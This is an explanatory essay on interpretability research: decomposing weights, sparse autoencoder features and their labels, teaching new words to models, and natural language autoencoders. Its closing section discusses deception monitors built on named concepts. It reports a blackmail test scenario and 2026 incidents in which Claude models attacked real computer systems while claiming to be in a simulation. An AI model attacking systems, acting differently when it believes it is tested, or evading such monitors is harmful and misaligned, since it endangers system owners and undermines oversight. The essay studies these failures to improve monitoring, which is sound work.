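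Splitting the weights into pieces avoids the problem with animals and attributes. When the activation vector is (0.7, 0.7), a piece that reads "bear" gets about 1 and a piece that reads size gets 0.7. Both readings are correct. The pieces have to add up to the original weights, but the readings don't have to add up to the activation vector.

There are many ways to split a table of weights, so the method also requires that only a few pieces matter on any input and that the network still works without the others. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues tested the first version on toy models in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. Apollo Research, which published the work, reports that the method largely recovered the separate mechanisms, including those of the disputed network with 50 neurons and 100 functions, but that it needed a lot of tuning and still mixed some mechanisms. Goodfire, an interpretability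 company that continued the work, describes the earlier methods as too brittle and too demanding of compute to use beyond toy models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a more stable version that needs less compute and worked on slightly larger toy models.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (May 2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues extended the method to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They used a stricter version, in which an algorithm searches for the most damaging way to remove pieces marked as unnecessary, in whole or in part. This catches errors that a simpler test would miss. For example, if two pieces push the output in opposite directions, removing both may change nothing even though removing either one alone does.

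The stricter test also discourages needlessly narrow pieces. Suppose the decomposition replaced a piece that reads size with separate pieces for the size of elephants, giraffes and other animals. On a text about elephants, the decomposition would mark only the elephant piece as necessary. But the test leaves some of the unnecessary pieces switched on, and these would distort the reading of the elephant's size because their directions overlap with the elephant piece's direction.

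Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether this works by varying the number of available pieces from half to four times the usual number. The number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that imitate a layer's computation, the number of features in use grew nearly as fast as the dictionary. If this result holds for larger models, enlarging a decomposition that has already found the pieces the model uses will not add pieces for concepts like "fat giraffe".

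### What the pieces read in a small language model

Many of the pieces respond to familiar concepts. In one layer, one piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", another to the word "it", and a third mostly to "there" and "here". Together they pick out phrases such as "it is" and "there are", which tend to introduce different kinds of text.

The model also uses general and specific categories together, as in the example with animals and attributes. When it has to close an angled bracket, some pieces respond only to angled brackets, some to opening brackets of any kind, and others to a wider class that includes commas. Removing the two most influential pieces cut the probability of the correct bracket from 0.547 to 0.046. Much of the lost probability went to other closing marks, such as a round bracket, so the model still represented that something needed closing.

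The sentence "The princess lost her crown" shows how a natural label can differ from the model's variable. To predict "her", the model carries information about femaleness from "princess" to the next word. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed one piece of this pathway, the top prediction changed to "his". The model doesn't seem to have a matching pathway for maleness, although the label "gender" would suggest one. In "The prince lost his crown", the corresponding pieces were active in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. When the researchers ran the princess sentence using only the six main pieces from the prince sentence, the model predicted "his". It seems to use male pronouns by default and change them when it detects a female subject.

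Such short explanations leave a lot out. Six pieces are enough to predict "her" in the princess sentence and raise its probability from 0.586 to 0.895. But when the algorithm could choose which other pieces to leave on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A set with a worst-case probability of 0.443 needed 150 pieces. The six pieces give a readable account of how the model could reach the answer but omit most of what it uses to rule out other words.

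Even the full decomposition is only approximate. When the model runs on only the pieces marked as necessary, it predicts text about as well as it did a tenth of the way through its original training. A long enough search also finds combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces whose removal ruins the output. Shi and colleagues point out that no outside group has checked the method, and that nobody has tested whether it separates real connections from interference in a case where the interference is known.

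Changing single pieces gives some further evidence that they are real parts of the model. Bushnaq and colleagues edited a piece that responds to the start of an emoticon so that the model would complete emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked, but the researchers had picked a favourable case, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects. In *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, results improved once the author limited training to the one piece whose label mentioned only German.

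When the researchers announced *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they wrote that the approach is more or less ready for models that people care about. One obstacle raised in a discussion of the paper is that the method relies on differences in when circuits matter, so it has trouble separating several circuits in a layer if they are all in use on every token. Variables that are always in use, which Bushnaq thought sparse autoencoders would miss, may therefore be difficult for this method too.

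People and language models still label each piece by looking at the text on which it is active. One piece on the princess pathway responds to female names but also to other contexts, many of them scientific. Bushnaq and colleagues could not make sense of another, which is active on short stretches of text, as though some closing mark were still to come. Pieces like these may be variables that nobody has a name for, or the method may have merged unrelated circuits. The researchers saw signs of merging in some decompositions, where a single piece seemed to serve one computation when its reading was strongly positive and an unrelated one when it was strongly negative. More examples of active text would not show which explanation is right, but the test proposed for an entropy direction might. That test compares equal readings that have different causes.

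## How far features found in large models match human concepts

People can find labels even for random directions, so a label alone doesn't show that a feature matches a human concept. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) use a further test from the philosopher Timo Freiesleben, who sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active when the input contains the concept, and changing the part must change the concept's role in the network's prediction. For example, a part represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and removing it stops the network from adding.

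The second condition excludes features that only correlate with a concept. For example, a feature for mornings might be active on most texts about coffee, but suppressing it would not stop the model from writing about coffee.

A feature that meets both conditions may still not be one of the variables the network computes with. In Bushnaq's imagined drawing network, adding the "giraffe" direction would produce a giraffe, even though the later layers use only the giraffe's attributes.

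### Named features that change behaviour

Ronge and colleagues repeated some of Anthropic's demonstrations on Llama 3.1 8B, using a public sparse autoencoder for each of its 32 layers. One of the roughly 32,000 features in layer 18 has the automatic label "mentions of coffee and related terms". It was active on a passage about a café in English, German and Japanese, and more active on sentences more closely related to coffee. When the researchers amplified it, the model named coffee, instead of a margarita, as its favourite drink. More abstract labels also matched how their features behaved. Amplifying a feature for regret and mourning made the model continue a cheerful opening about summer in a sorrowful tone.

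A harder test is whether people who have examined the features can predict the effect of removing them. Shi and colleagues describe such a test by Marks and colleagues (2025). A classifier learned to identify people's professions from data in which gender predicted profession perfectly, so it relied on gender. Its answers depended on 67 dictionary features in Pythia-70M, and an annotator removed the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for the group the classifier handled worst rose from 24.4 to 76 percent. Removing the same number of random features left it at 24.4 percent. Although the annotator knew which cue to look for, the features' apparent meanings were evidently a good guide to their effects.

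A single feature can also have a large effect. Shi and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 questions in one two-choice test correctly, but only 48.1 percent when researchers added a harmful intent. Suppressing one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93 percent.

Many published examples are selected successes, and results are weaker when researchers fix the concepts in advance. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that steering with dictionary features scored 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 2, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. A later study chose the features using labelled examples instead of automatic labels, and its score came close to that of a standard fine-tuning method. The dictionary therefore already contained better features, and bad labels caused part of the earlier low score.

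### How much the named features cover

Nobody knows what share of a large model's variables people could name. The available figures measure different things.

| Model | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2023) | Neurons for which GPT-4's explanation accounted for more than half of the variation | 5,203 of 307,000 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | Variation in one layer's activations that the dictionary reproduced | At least 65 percent |
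| An 18-layer model (2025) | Influence from input to output that ran only through dictionary features | 61 percent |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (2025) | Prompts for which an attribution graph gave a satisfying explanation | About a quarter |

An attribution graph shows which features influence which others on a single prompt. The GPT-2 figure is mainly of historical interest because it concerns neurons, which are hard to label if many variables share them. The next two figures describe how much the features capture, whether or not anyone can name them. The last figure depends on what the researchers themselves judged satisfying.

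Larger dictionaries leave less unexplained, but the gains shrink. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues estimated the unexplained share of the variation as

0.186 + 2.708 d^(−0.317),

where d is the number of dictionary entries. This gives about 31 percent for 16,000 entries and 22 percent for a million, and it never falls below 18.6 percent, although that floor is an extrapolation. The remainder matters to the model. When Marks and colleagues removed it from the main stream of activations between layers, the model's performance suffered badly.

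Some of the remainder probably comes from the tool itself, since the penalty on active entries also makes their readings too small. Some may be rare features that the dictionary has not learned, or quantities in use on nearly every input, which the penalty discourages. These quantities could include combined variables such as entropy, but also simple ones such as a word's position in the text.

The part of a concept's representation that people can put into words may be small and still have a large effect. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Gurnee and colleagues that gave each word a direction, based on how the activations affect the model's chance of producing that word now or later. For a typical concept, the best 16 of these directions captured only 6 to 7 percent of the variation in its representation. But when the researchers swapped this part for that of a second concept, the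 second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped everything else. The task was to name members of a category, which favours directions tied to words, so the rest of the representation may matter more for other tasks.

### Coffee and coffins

The feature in the title of Ronge and colleagues' paper is in layer 29, and its automatic label is "references to coffee". It responds to the token "coff", which begins both "coffee" and "coffin", so it does not blend drinks with funerals, as its activity on both words might suggest. Given the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model normally continued with "coffin". When the feature was suppressed, the model wrote "casket" instead.

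The model still referred to the same object, so the feature seems to affect the choice of word rather than the meaning, which is plausible for a feature so close to the output. It meets Freiesleben's first condition for coffee, because it is active when the word appears, but the casket result suggests that it fails the second and is a simple variable with the wrong label.

Other odd cases have similar explanations. A feature labelled "Morocco" also responds to "morsel" and "morals". Another, supposedly about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, also activates on the word "exposure" in photography, and suppressing it removed the word in that context too.

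One feature is labelled "drinks, particularly wine and coffee", but it is inactive on "coffee" alone and active after "cup of" and "drank", even in "cup of poison". Ronge and colleagues consider it too dependent on context to interpret under its current label. A label such as "what someone is drinking" might fit better, and it would name an ordinary concept.

A harder case is a feature labelled as being about climate change that is active on more than 96 percent of tokens. The label is clearly wrong, but it is not clear what should replace it. Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so their study does not estimate how common any of these problems are.

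### One concept, several entries

Layer 18 of the same model has five features with labels about coffee. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten words or phrases to suit each label, such as "WiFi" for the label about café culture. After adjustment for scale, the intended feature responded most strongly in only two of the five cases.

Larger dictionaries often split one feature into several. In Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet, a single feature for San Francisco in a dictionary of one million entries became two in a dictionary of four million and eleven in one of 34 million. The model does not necessarily have eleven variables for the city, because splitting a feature can improve the training score even when the split matches nothing in the data. Makelov and colleagues showed this with artificial data that had only two clusters of points, where a dictionary of 1,000 entries scored better than the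 best dictionary of two.

Splitting can also make a simple variable look strange. In GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues found a yes/no property of word order spread over at least ten entries. Each entry was active on a small set of prompts with no visible theme, and the sets hardly overlapped. Someone who examined only one entry could easily have mistaken it for a concept humans wouldn't recognise.

The entry for words beginning with S did not activate on "short" because a more specific entry represented the first letter instead, a failure called absorption. Chanin and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens with first letters in Gemma-2-2B. Average absorption rates reached about 35 percent and rose as dictionaries became larger and sparser. Absorption is a fault in the tool and does not require superposition, since it can occur even when the general and specific features have perpendicular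 directions.

A dictionary with too few entries has the opposite problem and merges features that often occur together. A merged entry may be an error in the dictionary, or the model itself may use a combined variable, since Elhage and colleagues' networks also merged correlated features when they lacked room to represent them separately. To find out which, one has to change the two features separately and see whether later layers respond differently.

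Dictionaries can also mistakenly divide a single quantity into pieces that are easy to name, like dividing entropy into "warm gas" and "gases mixing". Some models place the days of the week on a circle, which no single direction can capture. Llama 3.1 8B seems to represent years along a curved path, and most dictionaries that Bhalla and colleagues (2026) tested represented that path with some entries for the last digit and others for the decade. These labels are readable and fairly accurate, but they describe locations on the path rather than the path itself.

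Differences between two dictionaries trained on the same model, with only the random starting values changed, cannot come from the model. How much the dictionaries differ depends on the method. Leask and colleagues (2025) found that 94 percent of the entries in one 3,072-entry dictionary had a close counterpart in a second. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the entries that recur carry most of the useful information. The others mostly have weak effects and respond to rare word forms, though as a group they cover much the same part of the activation space each time. Similarly, the sum and difference of x and y carry the same information as x and y but use different axes. A label for an entry that does not recur may describe only a single training run.

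### Comparing similarity judgements

Psychologists have a method that works the same way for people and networks and doesn't use dictionaries. They show someone three objects and ask which is the odd one out. From many such choices, they estimate a short list of dimensions, such as "food-related" or "round", and each object's score on them, which is zero or more. Objects are similar if they score highly on the same dimensions.

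*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) compares 4.7 million human choices about 1,854 objects with 20 million choices derived from VGG-16, an older image classifier. Each of the network's choices paired the two images with the most similar activations and treated the third as the odd one out. The choices yielded 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. Two raters found the meaning unclear for similar shares, 7.35 percent of the human dimensions and 8.57 percent of the network's. But the human dimensions mostly concerned what things are, while many more of the network's concerned what things look like, or mixed the two.

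The labels also made the match look closer than it was. When Mahner and colleagues generated images to score as high as possible on one of the network's dimensions, the images seemed to fit the label people had given that dimension. But a direct comparison with the human dimensions showed that the network's dimensions only approximated them and followed single properties less consistently than their labels suggested. A variable that combines concepts could cause this kind of mismatch. For instance, if animals in the training photographs were often behind wire, a network might have one variable for both animals and cages because nothing in training required it to separate them.

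Language models come closer to people in some respects. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from models and derived 66 dimensions that people could interpret. *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment* reports that similarity ratings from GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 closely, though not perfectly, match human ones. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models with people on about 4,442 words and found a weaker match for what people learn through their bodies.

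All of these studies derive their dimensions from choices or ratings, so the dimensions need not be variables inside the model. The same applies to dimensions derived from people's judgements. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists 66 dimensions behind human judgements, with labels that include "wood-related or brown", "paper-related or flat" and "decay-related or grainy". These would look like mixtures if a researcher found them in a network. People have separate concepts of wood and brown, but the two occur together so often that one dimension is enough to predict most choices. A blended dimension in a network's choices is therefore weak evidence that the network can't separate the parts.

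The match also depends on what the network learned to do. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* compares image networks with the same structure, training images and random starting values. Those that learned to reproduce a language model's representations matched human judgements better than those that learned category labels. Both kinds had the same number of neurons, so a shortage of neurons can't explain the difference. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, further training on simulated human judgements raised several vision models' agreement with people by 21 to 74 percent.

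### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Image classifiers provide evidence of unfamiliar features that does not depend on anyone's labels. An adversarial example is an image altered too faintly for people to notice, but in a way that makes a classifier err, such as by mistaking a dog for a cat. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered each photo in a collection of small photos to push a classifier towards a randomly chosen class, then labelled the photo as that class. A photo that still looked like a dog might therefore be labelled "cat".

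The labels would have seemed random to a person. But a new network trained only on these photos classified 63 percent of ordinary photos correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The faint changes must have contained patterns that also predict the class of ordinary photos. These patterns are natural in the sense that they are real regularities in the data, though people don't recognise them.

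The philosopher Cameron Buckner asked in 2020 whether such patterns are reliable subjects for science or artefacts of how networks process images. The difference matters when a network is given new data. A pattern that comes from the texture of fur should still work on photos from a new camera, but one that comes from how the images in a particular collection were compressed may not.

Adversarial errors may instead come from interference between features. Suppose a network's "cat" direction overlaps with 400 other feature directions by 0.05 each. Changing each of those features by only 0.05, with the right sign, changes the "cat" reading by 400 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1, as much as a real cat would. On this account, the network has a variable that represents only cats, and the attacker exploits the overlap between its direction and those of other features. Elhage and colleagues found that their small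 networks became more than three times as vulnerable to such attacks as superposition formed. Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that training a larger image network to resist attacks changed its degree of superposition.

Interference peculiar to one network would not explain why a second network could learn from the altered photos. But interference can also reflect patterns in the data. In Prieto and colleagues' networks, the directions for words that often occur together overlapped. If image networks are similar, an attack towards "cat" would add faint traces of things that often appear with cats, and another network could learn from those. The two explanations may therefore describe the same errors. There may also be more than one kind of error. In a reply to Ilyas and colleagues, Preetum Nakkiran presented adversarial images from which a new network learned nothing useful.

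### Distinctions that no human has

Pierucci and colleagues argue that language models may also use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, which they call xeno-representations. In their view, interpretability research nearly always finds familiar concepts mostly because it looks for them. Researchers need labelled examples to train a classifier that detects a property in a model's activations, and they start from a description of a personality trait to find a direction for it. Sparse autoencoders do not start from labels, but researchers usually judge their features by how easy they are to label.

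Published examples may be a poor guide to how many of a model's features match human concepts. If researchers mainly report features they can name, nearly all the reported features will have names, whatever share of the model's features can be named. This possible bias makes that share more uncertain, but it isn't evidence that the share is low.

Pierucci and colleagues also offer a counting argument. A property of a network's internal state can be any set of possible states, and there are far more such sets than descriptions. A layer of ten neurons that are each either on or off has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, possible properties. A 30-character alphabet allows only about 10¹⁴⁸ texts of up to a hundred characters, so almost none of the properties has a description that short. If the number of states is infinite, some properties have no finite description.

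The mathematics behind the count of possible properties is right, but almost all of those properties are arbitrary sets of states that play no part in any computation. The same mathematics applies to ten light switches and to Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's 50-neuron network. The network has vastly more possible properties than the switches, yet a list of codewords and a formula with three adjustable numbers reproduce most of what it does.

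Whatever a real network computes has a finite description, because its weights are a finite list of numbers. No real network therefore uses properties that lack a finite description. The interesting question is whether people can understand the descriptions of its variables, and we can't answer it by counting. Pierucci and colleagues say that whether models use such properties is an empirical matter, and their examples of xeno-representations are hypothetical.

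Small networks show that a model can, in principle, use a concept that people don't readily recognise. Some have learned to track a position on a hidden ring or the state of a qubit because their data made this useful. For large models, Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for an internal structure that researchers can find repeatedly, that consistently changes the model's behaviour when altered, and that people keep failing to describe or describe in conflicting ways. The "coff" feature would have met the first two conditions but not the third, because someone noticed the shared spelling. The third condition depends on who is trying to describe the structure. For example, an entropy direction would have met it until a physicist looked at the examples that Bushnaq's researcher could not explain.

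## Describing a variable that has no ready human name

A physicist could immediately explain the entropy direction, but other variables may correspond to concepts that nobody has yet. Researchers can still describe such a variable in other ways, or learn to measure and change it without describing it.

### Writing a formula in known concepts

The simplest method is to write the variable as a formula. Anyone who knows x and y understands x + y, even if they have no word for it. Pierucci and colleagues give the example of a mermaid, which people can easily imagine because they know what humans and fish are.

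A researcher can look for a formula by measuring some named quantities on many inputs, fitting a formula that predicts the variable from them, and testing it on new inputs. A stronger test is to replace the variable's value inside the network with the formula's prediction, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did with their helix for numbers.

For fixed amounts of monatomic gases, the entropy per mole is, apart from a constant,

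R [ln v + (3/2) ln T − Σ xᵢ ln xᵢ],

where v is the volume per mole, T is the temperature and xᵢ is the share of gas i. The last term is the part that mixing adds. A researcher could find this formula and use it without ever having heard of entropy.

But the formula would fail when ice melts, because the reading would rise while the temperature and composition stayed the same. The researcher could add terms for melting, boiling and dissolving salt. Each addition would be correct, but the formula would become a list of cases that couldn't be used to predict the next one. A physicist can replace the list with one idea, the number of microscopic arrangements. A formula that needs a new term for every new kind of input is probably missing a concept.

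A formula can also be too long to use. If a variable depends on ten yes/no concepts and each makes a fixed contribution, ten weights and a constant describe it. If every pair of concepts also matters, the description takes 56 numbers. If there is no pattern at all, the description is a table of 1,024 entries, or more than a million for twenty concepts. Nobody could reason with such a table, even if every concept in it were familiar.

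### Giving the variable a new word

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim want people to coin words for what models represent. They accept that any concept may have a long description, but argue that people also need short words. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and could not form words like "houseboat".

A new word can also prevent mistakes. In 2017 OpenAI described a neuron that tracked the sentiment of a text fairly well. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would call what it tracks "sentiment_M", with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment. An invented name for the entropy direction would likewise be safer than "temperature".

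Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also describe a way to teach a model a new word. Researchers add a token to the model's vocabulary and train only that token's vector, using pairs of responses, one with the desired property and one without it. The word comes to mean whatever makes the preferred responses more likely. The rest of the model does not change, so it behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

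Most of the first experiments taught a human concept to a model, but one tried to teach humans a concept from a model. Google's model Gemma scored its own responses, and the researchers trained a word on the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for responses that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. The word had some effect, but it revealed little about how Gemma scored responses beyond a tendency to score refusals low.

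In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple properties in a small version of Gemma, then asked the model for synonyms for each word and longer descriptions of its meaning. They checked each answer by putting it into the prompt in place of the new word. The table shows how much of the difference between Gemma's usual responses and the training examples each version of the prompt reproduced.

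| Property of the response | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence long | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Uses "like" often | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions, which another model compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, often worked nearly as well as the word itself. The synonyms were less reliable, and some made no sense to people. A model's explanation of a word can still work on models when people can't understand it. In an earlier informal test, for example, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced one-sentence responses. Asking for "a lack answer" shortened Gemma's responses from an average of 43 sentences to 16, and those of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

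Some synonyms may also reflect where training started. Training for the word that made Gemma use "like" often began from the vector for "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single".

A harder test used a property with no everyday name: Gemini would give the response a higher probability than a reference response. The model produced such responses 28 percent of the time with five examples in the prompt and 67 percent of the time with a trained word. But the researchers could define this property exactly before they started, which they could not do for a variable they did not understand.

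To train a word for the entropy direction, researchers would need pairs of texts in which the direction's reading differs. If the reading differed only because one gas was hotter, the word would probably come to mean "hot", so the pairs would also have to include mixing, expansion and melting. Researchers would then have to check that the word produces its responses through the entropy direction and not in some other way. Even then, the word would name the variable without explaining it.

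### Teaching people from examples

People learn many concepts from examples instead of definitions. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues successfully used examples to teach AlphaZero's chess concepts to four grandmasters, each of whom had won a world championship title in classical, blitz or women's chess. Earlier researchers had found familiar concepts in chess programs, such as king safety. According to Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that were new to people but general enough to teach.

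The choice of pupils matters because people learn best when a concept lies just beyond what they already know, and world champions are more likely than other players to be that close to AlphaZero's ideas. The researchers also selected concepts for being teachable, so their success does not show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim point out that nobody yet understands the general idea behind the Go program AlphaGo's famous move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016.

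A teacher could present the entropy direction in the same way, by showing pairs of containers with the reading for each. The examples might cover heating, expansion and mixing. The test would use other causes, such as melting ice, and cases where nothing should change, such as opening a valve between two tanks of helium. A learner who guessed which container had the higher reading in each of 20 pairs would get 15 or more right only about 2 percent of the time. A learner who scored that well would have grasped something about entropy, even if they couldn't define it.

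Chess also has an independent measure of success, because a good idea helps a player win. For most features of a language model, researchers can only check a learner's answers against the feature's own activation. If they have found the wrong direction, they will teach the wrong concept.

### Translating activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, had language models write the descriptions. One copy of the model under study, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector and writes a short text about it. Another copy, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, which the researchers measure as

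1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖².

Here h is the original vector, ĥ is the rebuilt one, h̄ is the average vector and E is an average over many inputs. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average vector. The two copies first learn from summaries written by Claude, which gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raises the score to 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions helped researchers trace a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. The descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was really Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training examples where the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. The researchers could also steer the model by editing a description and using the resulting change in the rebuilt vector. Replacing "rabbit"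 and related words with "mouse" and its equivalents changed the rhyme the model was planning about half the time.

However, the training rewards texts that help to rebuild the vector, whether or not they are true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, tested this on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, using false summaries written by Claude for the first stage of training. The finished autoencoder scored 0.68 at rebuilding the vector, almost as high as the 0.70 of one that started with normal summaries, although 99.3 percent of its claims about the text were implausible. Even with normal summaries, the share of plausible claims fell from 21 to 7.6 percent during the later training.

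One possible reason is that the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word seems to carry much of the information the reconstructor needs. Another is that false statements can be consistent. If the verbaliser always describes recipes as texts about dogs, the reconstructor can learn that "dogs" means a recipe.

The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 produced more truthful descriptions, though its reconstruction score was lower, at 0.61. According to the same post, 64 percent of its claims about a text's theme were plausible, but only 24 percent of its claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the exact wording does not seem to carry much hidden information. But that test would not detect a code in which "dogs" stands for recipes, because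 such a code survives translation.

A high score therefore shows that a text gives the reconstructor much of the information in the vector, but not that the text is true or names the model's variables. The description "two gases, mixed, at 300 K" might be enough to restore the entropy direction, because the reconstructor is a copy of the model and can compute the entropy from it. A description might also score well without conveying the entropy at all. If the direction accounts for 1 percent of the variation in the activations, losing it lowers the score by only about 0.01.

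Editing the text would be a better test. A researcher could change "separate" to "mixed" in one description and "300 K" to "476 K" in another. If the reconstructor captures entropy, its reading should rise by the same amount in both cases.

Another method, the Jacobian lens, starts from the words a model might output. Gurnee and colleagues present it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and use it to find the directions for words mentioned in the last section. The lens averages the effects of small changes to a layer's activations over a thousand prompts, and it can turn any activation vector into a list of words that the model tends to output.

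The basic lens covers only single-token words, and most of the model's features lie outside the part of its activity that these words describe. Anthropic reports that when researchers blocked that part, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts but lost its more advanced reasoning abilities.

If the model has learned the word "entropy", the lens might list it. If not, the lens might list "heat", "mixed" and "melting", because it averages over contexts in which entropy leads to different words. Bushnaq's researcher would probably find that list as puzzling as the original examples.

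### Using a variable before anyone can interpret it

Pierucci and colleagues distinguish identifying a variable from interpreting it. Researchers have identified a variable when they can locate it, measure it and change it with repeatable effects. They can do this before they know what it means, just as people used thermometers long before physicists understood heat.

The procedure begins with a search for a structure that recurs across many inputs. The researchers then fix how they will measure it and which outcome they expect it to affect, and test it on new data. Without this step, a search through thousands of directions and outcomes would be bound to find some impressive coincidences. The main test is whether changing the variable Z changes the outcome Y:

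P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z)).

The "do" means that the researchers set the value themselves rather than waiting for it to occur. They also change random directions by the same amount, to check that the effect does not come from disrupting the model in general.

To remove a variable, researchers need a sensible value to replace it with, and zero may be a poor choice. For example, a perfect crystal at absolute zero has zero entropy, so setting a model's entropy variable to zero might make the model treat a warm gas as a frozen crystal. The variable's value for a typical gas would be a better replacement.

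With this approach, researchers could learn a lot about the entropy direction without having a name for it. For example, they could learn which changes raise its reading by the same amount and what later layers use it for. Someone who knew all this would arguably already have the concept of entropy, even without the word for it.

But the procedure can only test the candidates it is given and, as with Bushnaq's animals and attributes, the activations alone may not determine which candidates are right. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) treats concepts as hidden causes of a network's activations and shows that different concepts can explain the same activations. In its simplest example, a network has two possible activations, u and v, each of which occurs half the time. They could come from two equally common concepts, one that always produces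 u and one that always produces v. They could also come from concept A, which is present three quarters of the time and produces u in two thirds of those cases and v in the rest, and concept B, which is present the remaining quarter of the time and always produces v.

Both explanations predict u and v equally often, so further observations of this kind cannot distinguish them. Yet under the first, v always indicates the same concept, while under the second, it is equally likely to come from A or B. Identifying a unique explanation requires assumptions about how common the concepts are and how they produce activations. Where those assumptions are doubtful, researchers again have to rely on interventions.

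### Detecting that a concept is missing

A concept bottleneck model first estimates a set of concepts that people have chosen and named from its input, then predicts the answer from those estimates alone. This makes its reasoning readable, but it may be less accurate if the set leaves out something important.

*Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for such gaps. Its example is someone who believes the Earth is flat, navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles, and expects one distance to grow whenever the other shrinks. But diving into the ocean brings a person closer to both poles at once. The contradiction arises because the flat-Earth believer has no concept of depth on a round Earth.

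The test compares two known concepts, r and l, with a direction j that a sparse autoencoder has found without labels. It gives each pair a similarity s between −1 and 1, and the three are "frustrated" if

sign(s_rl) ≠ sign(s_rj × s_lj).

This happens, for example, when two known concepts have opposing directions but the new direction is similar to both. The similarity measure gives more weight to differences that affect the model's answer. In 50 simulations each of a flat and a round Earth, frustration was significantly higher by this measure on the round one (p = 0.005). A measure based on ordinary angles did not clearly distinguish the two (p = 0.12). Parisini and colleagues also detected frustration in real language and vision tasks, where adding the missing concept changed how the model arranged the known ones.

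The test could sometimes reveal entropy. Suppose the data come mostly from rapid compressions, in which a gas gets hotter as its volume shrinks. The directions for temperature and volume might then be 120 degrees apart, which gives a similarity of −0.5. Entropy increases with both, so its direction might lie halfway between them, with a similarity of 0.5 to each. The product of these two similarities is positive, but the similarity between temperature and volume is negative, so the test would flag the entropy direction.

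But a direction halfway between two others is their sum, so the test would have found a useful combination of known concepts rather than missing information. The test could also fail to detect entropy. If hot gases in the data were usually mixed, temperature, mixing and entropy would all be consistent, and the test would find no contradiction. A flagged direction is worth investigating, but finding none does not show that the list of concepts is complete.

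### Monitors that depend on named concepts

Many safety monitors are designed to detect named concepts such as deception. Researchers collect examples of deceptive and honest behaviour and find a direction in the model's activations that separates them. The monitor raises an alarm when the reading along that direction is high. This can work well if the model has a variable close to what people mean by deception.

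Named concepts can reveal things that a model does not write down. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer but did not. Its written reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be a test, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' descriptions of its activations did.

But one name may cover several variables. Pierucci and colleagues review evidence that three things may vary partly independently: whether a model notices a test, whether it behaves differently as a result, and whether it has an internal representation of the test that researchers can steer. They also describe incidents in 2026 in which Claude models attacked real computer systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulated. One model, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. Making the evidence clearer did not reliably stop the attacks,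 and Anthropic warned against inferring what the model believed from what it wrote. A monitor that checked only for the belief "this is real" might therefore have missed whatever caused the attacks.

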